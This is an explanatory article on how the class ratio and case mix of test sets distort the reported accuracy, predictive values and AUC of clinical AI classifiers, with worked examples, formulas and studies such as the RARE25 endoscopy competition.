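# How Test Set Composition Distorts the Reported Accuracy of Clinical AI Classifiers

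## What a test set measures and what it is taken to show

A clinical AI classifier is a program that takes data about a patient, such as a mammogram or a photograph of the retina, and predicts whether the patient has a given condition. Before a hospital relies on such a program, its developers need to measure how often it is right. They do so by running it on a test set, which is a collection of past cases that have known diagnoses and that the program did not learn from.

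A classifier's reported accuracy depends on who is in the test set as well as how good the classifier is. Suppose one team tests a cancer classifier on advanced tumours and healthy volunteers, and another tests the same classifier on small early tumours and patients with benign lumps. The first team will almost certainly report higher accuracy. The mix of cases in a test set, called its composition, can make reported accuracy very different from what doctors will see in practice.

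### From held-out cases to the clinic

Developers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit the model on a training set, then use a tuning set to choose the model version and settings such as network size. They should use the test set only after making those choices. *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets* (Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues, 2022) sets out this division for health screening. It also warns against running many versions of a system on one test set and publishing the best result, which amounts to using the test set for tuning.

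Many AI developers call the tuning set a "validation set", while medical researchers use "validation" for the final test. RAPS reported in *FDA issues draft guidance* that the US Food and Drug Administration has asked companies to stop using the word for tuning. Some studies also leave unclear which data produced their results. Half of the cancer-imaging studies in the 2021 *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* documented two data sets or fewer, so readers could not rule out that the headline figure came from tuning data or even training data.

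Holding cases back guards against overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training cases and then scores too well on them. It does not ensure that the held-back cases resemble the intended-use population, meaning the patients on whom doctors will run the classifier. If a classifier finds 80% of the diseased cases in the test set, it follows that it will find about 80% of the diseased patients in the clinic only if the test set resembles that population. Chalkidou and colleagues note that studies often describe their patients in too little detail for anyone to check this resemblance. Regulators ask for it in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*.

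Test data come in three main kinds:

- In a random split, developers shuffle one data set and hold back a part of it.
- A later-period test set comes from the same hospitals, after the training data end.
- Outside-site data, which many authors call external data, come from hospitals that contributed nothing to training.

A random split gives the weakest support for inferring how a classifier will perform in its intended-use population. If the developers split carefully, the training and test sets share no patients, but they still come from the same source, so the test set will share any peculiarities of the original archive. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) calls the label "independent" a misnomer for such sets. Test data from a later period have a particular weakness in screening, where the same people return every few years, so a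 woman's old mammogram may be in the training set and her new one in the test set. Data from an outside site avoid both problems, but they may not resemble the intended-use population either. The same paper warns that data that merely happen to be available are often misleading.

### The basic measures

Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases, 500 with the disease and 500 without. The class ratio, diseased to non-diseased cases, is 1 to 1, and the prevalence, the share of cases with the disease, is 50%. The classifier flags 400 of the diseased cases and wrongly flags 25 of the others.

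| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 (true positives) | 25 (false positives) | 425 |
| Cleared | 100 (false negatives) | 475 (true negatives) | 575 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

All the common measures for a yes-or-no classifier come out of these four cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of diseased cases that the classifier flags | 400 / 500 | 0.80 |
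| Specificity | Share of non-diseased cases that it clears | 475 / 500 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that it classifies correctly | (400 + 475) / 1,000 | 0.875 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision | Share of flagged cases that are diseased | 400 / 425 | 0.94 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of cleared cases that are free of the disease | 475 / 575 | 0.83 |

Sensitivity and specificity each use a single column of the first table. The biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced them in 1947, in work on disagreement among radiologists. The Yale physician Alvan Feinstein, in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, later complained that they describe the test results of people whose diagnosis is already known, whereas a doctor has a result and wants to know the diagnosis. Answering the doctor's question requires PPV or NPV.

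But PPV and NPV are calculated along the rows, and each row includes people from both columns. Their values therefore depend on how many people are in each column, which the investigators in this example set at 500 and 500 before testing the classifier. Accuracy also depends on these numbers. It is exactly halfway between the sensitivity of 0.80 and the specificity of 0.95 because the two classes are the same size. Where the disease is rare, the same classifier's PPV would be far below 0.94.

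### Thresholds, the ROC curve and the AUC

Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody chooses a threshold above which a case counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more disease and raises more false alarms.

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a much simpler test, PSA density, which is the level of a prostate protein in the blood divided by the volume of the gland. Among 2,162 men who had a biopsy, 499 had clinically significant prostate cancer. At a threshold of 0.05, the test caught 99.6% of the cancers but cleared just 3% of the men without cancer, so it would have spared hardly anyone a biopsy. At 0.08, it caught 98% of the cancers and cleared 16% of the other men. At 0.15, sensitivity fell to 72% and specificity rose to 57%. The test and the men were the same at every threshold, so a reader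 learns very little from a sensitivity quoted without its specificity, or from either quoted without the threshold.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's sensitivity at every threshold against 1 minus its specificity, which is the share of non-diseased cases that the classifier wrongly flags. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the graph in one number. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines it as the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen person with the disease above a randomly chosen person without it. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

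Suppose three diseased patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each diseased patient with each healthy one gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The diseased patient scores higher in 11 of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

The balanced table above records only one threshold, so it gives a range for the AUC rather than a single value. Its 500 diseased and 500 non-diseased cases form 250,000 pairs. In 400 × 475 = 190,000 of them, the diseased case lies above the threshold and the non-diseased case below it, so the ranking must be right. In 100 × 25 = 2,500 pairs, the positions are reversed and the ranking must be wrong. In the remaining 57,500 pairs, both cases lie on the same side of the threshold and the ranking could be right or wrong, so the AUC could be anywhere between 0.76 and 0.99.

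Each pair used to compute the AUC has one diseased and one non-diseased case, so adding more cases of the same kind to one class doesn't change the AUC, apart from chance variation. Some papers instead report the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity (AUPRC), which changes with prevalence because precision does. Neither area depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. If a classifier is well calibrated and gives 100 patients a risk of 30%, about 30 of them should turn out to have the disease. A classifier can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated.

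### Why test sets are rarely natural samples

The obvious way to make a test set resemble the clinic is to include every patient seen over a period of time, or a random sample of them. Chalkidou and colleagues recommend this, but few developers manage it.

One obstacle is that a rare disease makes it hard to collect enough cases. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 100 to 200 cases in its smaller class. If 5 in every 1,000 people screened have the disease, finding 100 cases takes 20,000 people, and finding the 500 in the balanced table takes 100,000. Developers therefore enrich the test set, giving it a higher share of diseased cases than the intended-use population has. The careful way, which Chalkidou and colleagues call a hybrid study, is to enrol patients consecutively,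 keep everyone who has the disease and draw a random sample of the rest. Even this narrows the range of non-diseased people somewhat. The quicker way is to take known cancer cases from one source and known healthy people from another. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* cautions that separate sampling tends to bring in people whose disease status is more clear-cut than that of the patients doctors see in practice.

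Labels cost money, and researchers cannot ethically obtain the most reliable label for some patients. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious breast lump is cancer, but no doctor would biopsy a woman whose mammogram looked normal, so researchers have to follow her for years to see whether a tumour appears. For diabetic eye disease, the only available standard is human judgement, ideally from a panel of experts. Chalkidou and colleagues advise against dropping images on which the experts disagree, because this removes hard cases and makes the test set easier than real clinical cases.

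Researchers also choose test sets for convenience. Chalkidou and colleagues cite a review of 11 studies of AI for diabetic eye screening, eight of which used one of two public image collections as a test set. In one of these, Messidor-2, only 4% of the images are of insufficient quality, so testing on it may overstate a program's accuracy in ordinary screening clinics. Hospital archives can also lack poor images, since staff may have retaken a blurred image until it was readable and kept only the last attempt.

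### Three ways composition can depart from practice

A test set can differ from the intended-use population in its class ratio, in the kinds of cases that fill each class, and in the hospitals that supply them.

The class ratio is the easiest of these to see and, taken alone, the easiest to correct for. If developers add diseased cases of the same kind as before, PPV, NPV and accuracy change but sensitivity and specificity do not. On this basis, Monaghan and colleagues tell readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, though they briefly acknowledge that study design and population can shift both. Usher-Smith and colleagues had argued five years earlier that the conditions for such stability rarely hold. Most diseases fall on a continuum from clearly absent to clearly present, tests go wrong most often near the dividing line, and populations with different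 prevalence usually have different numbers of people near it. Monaghan and colleagues are right about the arithmetic, but in real data the class ratio seldom changes alone.

A test set's spectrum is the kinds of cases it contains in each class, meaning how severe the disease is among the diseased and what other conditions the non-diseased have. Feinstein imagined a diagnostic test that actually responds to malnutrition. Investigators try it on hospital patients with cancer, many of them malnourished, and on healthy secretaries and technicians, and it appears to be an excellent cancer test. In use, it misses well-nourished people with early cancer and flags malnourished people who have had a stroke. To prevent this, he wanted every evaluation to include at least four groups: people with the disease and no symptoms, people with the disease and the full variety of its symptoms, people with similar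 symptoms from another cause, and people with other diseases that could mimic the target in the same organ or on the same laboratory measurements.

Some real studies have resembled Feinstein's invented one. *Assessing the Evidence Base for Cancer Screening as New Technologies are Developed* (Ransohoff, 2020) describes a 2006 study of a blood test for prostate cancer that reported sensitivity and specificity near 100%. The cancer patients were all men, with an average age of 67, while the controls had an average age of 35 and 58% of them were women. The test could have separated the two groups by detecting any substance in the blood that varies with age or sex.

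A narrow spectrum of patients can also lower a classifier's measured performance, because similar patients are hard to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUC was 0.76 in their development data and 0.64 in new data from clinical trials. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the second figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop occurred because the trial participants were more alike, not because the models were faulty.

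Hospitals differ in both of these respects, and in their equipment and routines. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a study of ovarian tumours across 17 centres, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere. Images can reflect a hospital's routines. A deep-learning model for hip fracture reached an AUC of 0.78 on a random split of X-rays from several sites. When researchers compared fracture cases only with non-fracture cases of similar age, sex, body mass index, pain and history of falls, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered the image, it was 0.52, barely better than chance. Some of the lost performance came from legitimate predictors such as age, which does affect the risk of a fracture. But a model that relies on the scanner's manufacturer, which has no bearing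 on that risk, may be of little use in a hospital with different machines.

### Where the concern came from

Concern about the composition of test groups long predates medical AI. In 1975 Feinstein argued that sensitivity and specificity depend on the "clinical composition of the tested groups, not just their sizes". Three years later he and David Ransohoff published *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, which later writers usually treat as the origin of the idea. They wanted to know why so many diagnostic tests had been introduced with optimism and then proved worthless. They reviewed a series of investigations and found two recurring faults: the range of diseased and non-diseased patients was too narrow, and researchers did not keep the reading of the test separate from the true diagnosis.

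One of their two examples was carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein in the blood. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett recount its history in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*. Early investigators found raised CEA in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum, and much lower levels in healthy people. The test proved much less accurate when others tried it on less advanced cancers and on patients with other bowel disorders, and doctors stopped using it for diagnosis. Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, measured CEA in 956 older residents of an Australian town. Over the next four years, 6 of the 44 people who tested positive died of a cancer associated with CEA, while 18 such cancers appeared among those who had tested negative.

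*Evaluation of serum CEA, CYFRA21-1 and CA125 for the early detection* (2015) found that CEA at its usual threshold had a sensitivity of 25% in blood taken within the year before a diagnosis of colorectal cancer, compared with the earlier result of 35 out of 36 (97%). The choice of comparison group is still a problem. The 2026 meta-analysis *Diagnostic value of combined serum CEA and CA19-9 in colorectal cancer* lists among its limitations that some studies used healthy people as controls and others used patients with benign bowel disease.

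## How the class ratio changes accuracy and predictive values

The classifier in the background example had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 on 500 diseased and 500 non-diseased cases. Suppose a hospital uses it in a screening programme where 1% of people have the disease, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Of 100,000 people screened, 1,000 have the disease, and the classifier flags 800 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 people without the disease, which adds 4,950 false positives. Someone with a positive result therefore has a 14% chance of having the disease (800 out of 5,750), whereas the PPV in the test set was 94%.

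Accuracy has risen from 0.875 to 0.95, but this doesn't show that the classifier performs well, since a program that called everyone healthy would score 0.99 here and never find a case.

The classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity in both settings, and only the class ratio differs. In practice, both often change with the patients too, but holding them fixed shows the effect of the class ratio alone.

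### Deriving the formulas

Write Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and π for prevalence. Each cell of the two-by-two table is then a share of the whole group:

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Se·π | (1 − Sp)·(1 − π) |
| Cleared | (1 − Se)·π | Sp·(1 − π) |

Adding the two correct cells gives accuracy, and dividing along the rows gives PPV and NPV:

Accuracy = Se·π + Sp·(1 − π)

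PPV = Se·π / [Se·π + (1 − Sp)·(1 − π)]

NPV = Sp·(1 − π) / [Sp·(1 − π) + (1 − Se)·π]

The last two are forms of Bayes' rule. The effect of prevalence on PPV is easier to see in odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [π / (1 − π)] × [Se / (1 − Sp)]

The second factor is a property of the classifier and equals 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 in the example, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 16 in both the balanced test set and the screening programme. In the balanced test set, the odds before the test are 1 to 1, and a positive result raises them to 16 to 1, a PPV of 0.94. In the screening programme, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 16 to 99, a PPV of 0.14.

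Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the proportions of people with and without the disease, which investigators set when they decide how many of each to include. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, write it as Sp + (Se − Sp)·π, where π is the prevalence. Accuracy therefore changes linearly with prevalence, rising if sensitivity is higher than specificity and falling if it is lower. They apply this to a textbook study of the exercise electrocardiogram, in which 227 of 350 patients had coronary disease. The test had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 91%, and its accuracy in the study was 0.71. Its accuracy would be 0.89 at a prevalence of 5% and 0.63 at a prevalence of 90%. Positive predictive value, in contrast, rises with prevalence. It was 0.93 in the study and would be about 0.26 at a prevalence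 of 5%, even though accuracy is highest there.

Readers should not apply the accuracy and predictive values from an artificial sample to clinical practice, but sensitivity and specificity are still relevant to diagnosis. Grunau and Linn conclude that these two measures are irrelevant because they come from artificial samples, but their own formula for accuracy in practice uses both.

Accuracy also needs to be compared with that of the trivial rule of calling everyone healthy, which is 1 − π. A classifier beats this rule only when it produces more true positives than false positives, which means a PPV above 0.5. The example classifier's PPV is below 0.5 when prevalence is below about 5.9%.

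| Prevalence | Accuracy | Accuracy of calling everyone healthy | PPV | NPV | False alarms per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.94 | 0.826 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.935 | 0.900 | 0.64 | 0.977 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0.949 | 0.990 | 0.14 | 0.998 | 6.2 |
| 0.5% | 0.949 | 0.995 | 0.07 | 0.999 | 12.4 |

The high NPVs at the bottom are no more impressive than the accuracy. At a prevalence of 1%, a person has a 99% chance of being free of the disease before testing, and a negative result raises that chance to 99.8%.

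Researchers can rarely check the PPV formula against reality, because they seldom learn the true status of every flagged case in several populations. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, were able to do so in finance. They ran a program that detects economic announcements from sudden price movements, and compared its detections with the official release dates. On one set of dates every candidate was a real announcement, on another 82% were, and on a third about 10% were. The program's precision, or PPV, was 1.00, 0.91 and 0.18 respectively. Averaging the first two figures would have given a prediction of 0.955 for the third set, while the formula gave 0.177, against a measured 0.183. The formula calculation used the program's sensitivity on the third set, so it was not a blind forecast, but the average sensitivity from the other two sets would still have given about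 0.20.

### Which measures change with prevalence

Accuracy, PPV and NPV all change with prevalence, and so does any measure calculated from them. The F1 score, popular in machine learning, is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, 2 × PPV × Se / (PPV + Se). For the example classifier, it falls from 0.86 at a prevalence of 50% to 0.24 at 1%. AUPRC also changes with prevalence. A classifier that ranks cases at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.5 means no skill in a balanced test set but a great deal of skill in one where 1% of people are ill.

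Sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same when the class ratio changes. So does balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.875 in every row of the table above. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated three classifiers of different skill and tested each on 10,000 cases at class ratios of 1 to 1, 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, repeating every test 1,000 times. The median AUC of each classifier was constant, while AUPRC and F1 changed greatly.

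The stable measures allow a fair comparison between classifiers tested at different class ratios. But because these measures don't change with the class ratio, readers can't tell from them how many false alarms to expect. With the same balanced accuracy of 0.875, the classifier raises one false alarm for every 16 cases it finds in the test set, but six for every case it finds in the screening programme.

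Whether six false alarms per case found is too many depends on what happens to the people flagged. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain how to quantify this, using a model that helps surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive surgery for an ovarian tumour. If surgeons choose the extensive operation whenever the risk of cancer is at least 10%, they accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. If the same ratio applied to the screening programme, the example classifier would be worth using at a prevalence of 1%, with about six false alarms per case found. At 0.5%, with about twelve, it would do more harm than good, even though its sensitivity, specificity and AUC would be unchanged.

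F1 also weighs one type of error against another, but doctors and patients did not choose the weighting. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures by two criteria. The first was whether a model that gives the correct probabilities gets the best expected score. The second was whether the measure either reflects only statistical performance or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both.

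### The dispute over AUC and AUPRC

Many machine-learning researchers believe that AUPRC is a better measure than the AUC when one class is rare. They point to the false-positive rate, the horizontal axis of the ROC curve. In the screening programme, a rise in this rate from 1% to 2% would hardly show on the graph, but it would add 990 false alarms to a programme with only 1,000 cases to find, and precision would fall sharply. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives this reason for calling the AUC potentially deceptive under severe imbalance. In *The precision: recall curve overcame the optimism*, Ozenne, Subtil and Maucort-Boulch also favoured AUPRC for medical use, based on simulated biomarkers.

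Richardson and colleagues trace the advice to use precision-recall curves on imbalanced data to an aside in a much-cited paper by Davis and Goadrich, who argued that ROC curves can look too optimistic when the classes are very unequal but offered no data to show it. Richardson and colleagues argue that imbalance does not inflate the AUC. In one of their simulations, the same point on the same ROC curve corresponds to a PPV of 0.87 at a class ratio of 1 to 9 and 0.39 at 1 to 99, and anyone who knows the prevalence can work out the PPV from the curve. AUPRC depends on both the classifier's performance and the data set's class ratio, and they could not separate the two. They tried subtracting the score of a random classifier, dividing by it, and rescaling between it and 1, but the result still depended on the class ratio.

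*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows exactly how the two measures differ. Both can be calculated from the false-positive rates found by setting the threshold at each diseased case's score in turn. The AUC is 1 minus the average of these rates. For AUPRC, each rate is first divided by the share of all cases that score above its threshold, and AUPRC is 1 minus the average of the results multiplied by 1 − π. Few cases score above a threshold near the top of the ranking, so the division gives false positives there much more weight.

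Suppose a classifier ranks ten patients, two of them diseased, and puts the diseased ones second and sixth. The AUC is 11/16, or 0.69. The AUPRC, computed as usual by averaging the precision at each diseased case, is 0.42. If a new version swaps the first two patients, so that a diseased one ranks first, the AUC rises to 0.75 and the AUPRC to 0.67. If it instead swaps the fifth and sixth, the AUC again rises to 0.75, but the AUPRC rises only to 0.45. The two corrections raise the AUC equally, whatever the class ratio.

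McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between AUPRC and the AUC should depend on which errors matter. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and users will act only on the highest scores, as when a drug company picks a few molecules for costly experiments. They recommend the AUC for cancer screening, where a missed case is the worse error. Screening uses a low threshold, so mistakes at the top of the ranking do not affect which cancers are missed.

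They also found that selecting models by AUPRC can be unfair to patient groups with low prevalence. If one group has a much higher prevalence than another, its members will fill the top of the ranking, and developers who select models by AUPRC will tend to improve the ranking within that group. In simulations with prevalences of 5% and 1%, selection by AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group, and in one version the AUC within the lower-prevalence group fell. On four real data sets the effect was mild, and it was mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. Their proof also assumes perfect calibration in the low-prevalence group, so it shows a risk but does not establish that every model chosen by AUPRC is unfair.

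McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called AUPRC the better measure under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source for this claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

Van Calster and colleagues agree that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another name for the AUC). They add that AUPRC leaves out true negatives, who in medicine are the patients spared a needless procedure. When only low false-positive rates are of interest, Richardson and colleagues suggest computing the AUC over that part of the curve alone. Van Calster and colleagues object that a fixed limit on the false-positive rate has no basis in the costs of errors, since the acceptable limit depends on prevalence and sensitivity. They would report the whole AUC and measure clinical usefulness separately.

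*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), which covers the search for a rare heart condition in electrocardiograms, still uses average precision as the main measure for choosing a model, because a screening tool acts on the highest-ranked cases. It also reports the AUC and warns that average precision is not comparable between data sets of different prevalence. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the areas under both the ROC and precision-recall curves for applications that must cap the share of false detections, and measures sensitivity under that cap instead. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) notes that neither area directly shows where to set the threshold.

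The critics are right that the AUC does not overstate a classifier's ability to rank patients when disease is rare, but their opponents are right that a doctor cannot judge the burden of false alarms from it. The AUPRC does not solve this problem well when the test set is enriched. Computing it at a prevalence of 50% gives a number that applies to no clinic and usually makes the classifier look better than it would in practice. Doctors can judge the burden directly from sensitivity and specificity at a stated threshold, together with the PPV calculated for the prevalence in the intended-use population.

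### RARE25: one set of images at two class ratios

RARE25, a 2025 competition described in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), shows how far the class ratio can change a published result. It concerned Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the lower oesophagus that develops in some people with long-term acid reflux and raises their risk of cancer. Doctors regularly examine these patients with an endoscope for neoplasia, which is early cancer or the abnormal tissue that precedes it, but seldom find any. Teams in the competition built classifiers to pick out the few images that show neoplasia.

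The organizers released 2,937 normal and 158 neoplastic images for training. Twenty teams submitted during the development phase, and 11 teams from seven countries entered the final test. The private test set held 23,176 normal and 3,232 neoplastic images, with cases from 12 hospitals. Jaspers and colleagues describe it as reflecting the low prevalence of routine surveillance, but 12% of its images show neoplasia. To reach a realistic class ratio, they kept all the normal images and randomly drew about 232 neoplastic ones, with replacement, which gave 100 normal images for each neoplastic one. They did this 1,000 times and took the median of each measure.

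The main measure was the PPV at the threshold where a classifier detects 90% of the neoplastic images. A team from the German Cancer Research Center won with a combination of 40 models that had an AUC of 0.920 on the full test set. The combination's PPV was 0.320 on the full set and 0.035 at a ratio of 100 non-neoplastic images to 1 neoplastic image. No team reached 0.04 at that ratio.

Bayes' rule predicts nearly all of this fall. At 90% sensitivity, the winner flags about 2,909 of the 3,232 neoplastic images. If these are 32% of all flagged images, the rest are about 6,180 false alarms, and the false-positive rate is 6,180 / 23,176, or about 0.27. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the same rate still gives 6,180 false alarms, but there are only about 209 true positives, so the PPV is 209 / 6,389, or about 0.033. The reported median of 0.035 is slightly higher, perhaps because each resample has its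 own threshold for 90% sensitivity, set from few neoplastic images.

PPV fell substantially under realistic prevalence, which Jaspers and colleagues describe as a degradation in performance. The classifiers still told the images apart equally well, since the organizers reused the same images and scores. The false-positive rate is more informative. To catch 90% of the neoplasia, the best of 11 teams had to flag about one in four normal images. That rate was the same at 12% prevalence, where a PPV of 0.32 made it look tolerable. In use, it would mean nearly 30 false alarms for each neoplastic image found. These are counts of images, and one examination can produce many, so they do not translate directly into false alarms per patient.

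The competition is also relevant to the choice between AUC and AUPRC. The top team by AUPRC changed with the class ratio. The German team came first on the full test set, with 0.822, but at 100 to 1 a team from the University of Tokyo had the highest median, 0.532. The German team came first in 60.4% of the resamples by AUC and in 60.0% by PPV at 90% sensitivity, so the likely winner by AUC was the same as by the clinical measure, while the likely winner by AUPRC was different. This is expected from McDermott and colleagues' analysis, because a threshold that catches 90% of the cases lies far down the ranked predictions, while AUPRC depends mostly on the top.

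Accuracy means little at such ratios, as results from another entrant, the University of York's team, show. The team held back a fifth of the training images and measured 97.25% accuracy on them, but labelling every image normal would have scored about 95%. The classifier found 21 of the 32 neoplastic images in this sample. When the team lowered the threshold to catch 90% of them, the PPV was 0.089.

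### When balancing the classes reverses a comparison

A class-balanced test set can also change which of two methods looks better. Accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, weighted by how common each class is. Suppose method A is right on 60% of a common tissue and 20% of a rare one, and method B on 50% and 40%. B is more accurate in a balanced sample, by 45% to 40%, but if the common tissue makes up 80% of real cases, A is more accurate on those cases, by 52% to 48%.

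Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) report such a reversal in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*. They asked MedGemma, which takes both images and text, to sort microscope images of bowel tissue into nine types, and they varied the requested answer format. They used two full data sets, of 10,004 and 7,180 images, and a balanced sample from each with 200 images per type. In the full data sets, some types were up to four times more or less common than in an even split.

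The researchers compared asking the model for the three most likely types with asking for a single type and a stated confidence. Asking for three types scored about 4.9 percentage points higher on the balanced samples. It scored 2.6 points lower on the full first data set, but 6.9 points higher on the second. The researchers had planned to present the advantage as one of their main results, but withdrew it. They attribute the reversal to the model's very uneven ability across types, since it almost never recognized mucus, for example, and did much better on cancerous tissue.

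The study's principal finding was that the classifier performed badly when the request asked for probabilities for all nine types and forbade any reasoning or chosen answer. Accuracy with this request was 0.18 and 0.20 on the balanced samples and 0.22 and 0.27 on the whole data sets, where guessing would give 0.11. The collapse occurred at both class ratios but was larger on the balanced samples, although Sinhal and colleagues write that the balanced sample "understated" it. Compared with the three-type request, accuracy on the first data set was 19.6 points lower in the balanced sample and 14.8 points lower in the whole set. On the second, it was 18.5 and 13.4 points lower.

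### Why developers enrich test sets

Enrichment is still useful when a disease is rare, because it makes the estimate of sensitivity more precise. A test set with the natural class ratio gives the right PPV on average, but it contains few diseased cases from which to estimate sensitivity. Suppose developers can label 1,000 cases. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample contains about 10 diseased people. If the classifier finds 8 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.94, so the classifier might miss anywhere from 6% to 51% of diseased people. If the developers instead include 500 diseased people and the classifier finds 400, the estimate is still 0.80, but the interval runs from 0.76 to 0.83.

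Developers can also start from the precision they want. For a sensitivity near 0.80 and a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points, the usual approximation gives

n = 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 246 diseased cases.

A random sample at 1% prevalence would need about 24,600 people to supply 246 diseased cases. Estimating a specificity near 0.95 with a confidence interval of plus or minus 2 points requires 457 non-diseased cases. An enriched test set could therefore meet both the sensitivity and specificity targets with 703 labelled cases, about one thirty-fifth as many as the random sample.

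The organizers of RARE25 gave up some of this advantage when they resampled. With 232 neoplastic images, an estimated sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. With all 3,232, the margin is about 1 point. (Both calculations treat the images as independent, although images from the same patient are not.) The organizers could have kept every image and used the formula to calculate the PPV for a ratio of 100 to 1.

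Sampling weights make the same adjustment case by case. Suppose the developers drew the balanced test set from an archive of 100,000 people, 1,000 of them diseased. They took 500 of the diseased people, so each represents 2 people in the archive, and 500 of the 99,000 others, so each of those represents 198.

| | Cases in the test set | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 2 | 800 |
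| False negatives | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| False positives | 25 | 198 | 4,950 |
| True negatives | 475 | 198 | 94,050 |

The weighted counts match those of the screening programme and give its PPV of 0.14. The developers can also correct the precision-recall curve by applying the weights at every threshold. The weights don't change the AUC, because every positive-negative pair receives the same weight.

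Reweighting works only if the developers drew cases at random within each class and know the sampling fractions. If they sampled some subgroups more heavily than others, each subgroup needs its own weight. Suppose 10% of the healthy people in the archive have a benign lump, and the developers took 250 healthy people with lumps and 250 without. The classifier wrongly flags 20 of those with lumps and 5 of those without. Applying the single weight of 198 to all 500 gives a false-positive rate of 5%. With separate weights, the rate is 0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 2% = 2.6%, and the PPV is 0.24 instead of 0.14.

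Every kind of patient in the archive must also have had some chance of selection. If the developers dropped blurred images, or cases on which the experts disagreed, weighting cannot restore them. The archive must also resemble the intended-use population. If only the prevalence differs, developers can put the new prevalence into the formulas, but this assumes that the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity in the new patients at the same threshold. A test set that combines known cancers from a specialist centre with healthy volunteers from elsewhere meets neither condition, even if the developers recorded its class ratio exactly.

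Finally, the test set needs enough cases of both classes. Every candidate on Huang and colleagues' first set of dates was a real announcement, so the detector could not produce a false positive, and its perfect precision was no evidence about its false-positive rate. Balanced test sets have a milder form of this problem. The 4,950 false positives in the weighted table are scaled up from 25 observed ones. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from 3.4% to 7.3%, so even if the sensitivity were exactly 0.80, the PPV at 1% prevalence could be from 0.10 to 0.19. With 5,000 non-diseased cases instead of 500, and the same error rate, the range would narrow to between 0.13 and 0.16. Developers who want to predict the PPV for a rare disease should therefore collect as many diseased cases as they can, and many more healthy cases than diseased ones.

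## How the choice of cases changes sensitivity and specificity

The formulas for PPV and NPV give the right values for a new clinic only if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same there as in the test set, and often they are not. A classifier detects some forms of a disease more easily than others, and it rules out the disease more easily in some healthy people than in others. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore averages over the kinds of patients in the test set, and they change when the mix changes.

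### Averages over a mix of patients

Suppose a classifier detects 95% of advanced cases and 60% of early ones. If 80% of the diseased cases in the test set are advanced, its sensitivity is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88.

Suppose a classifier detects 95% of advanced cases and 60% of other cases. If 30% of the diseased people in a screening programme have advanced disease, the classifier's sensitivity is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.705.

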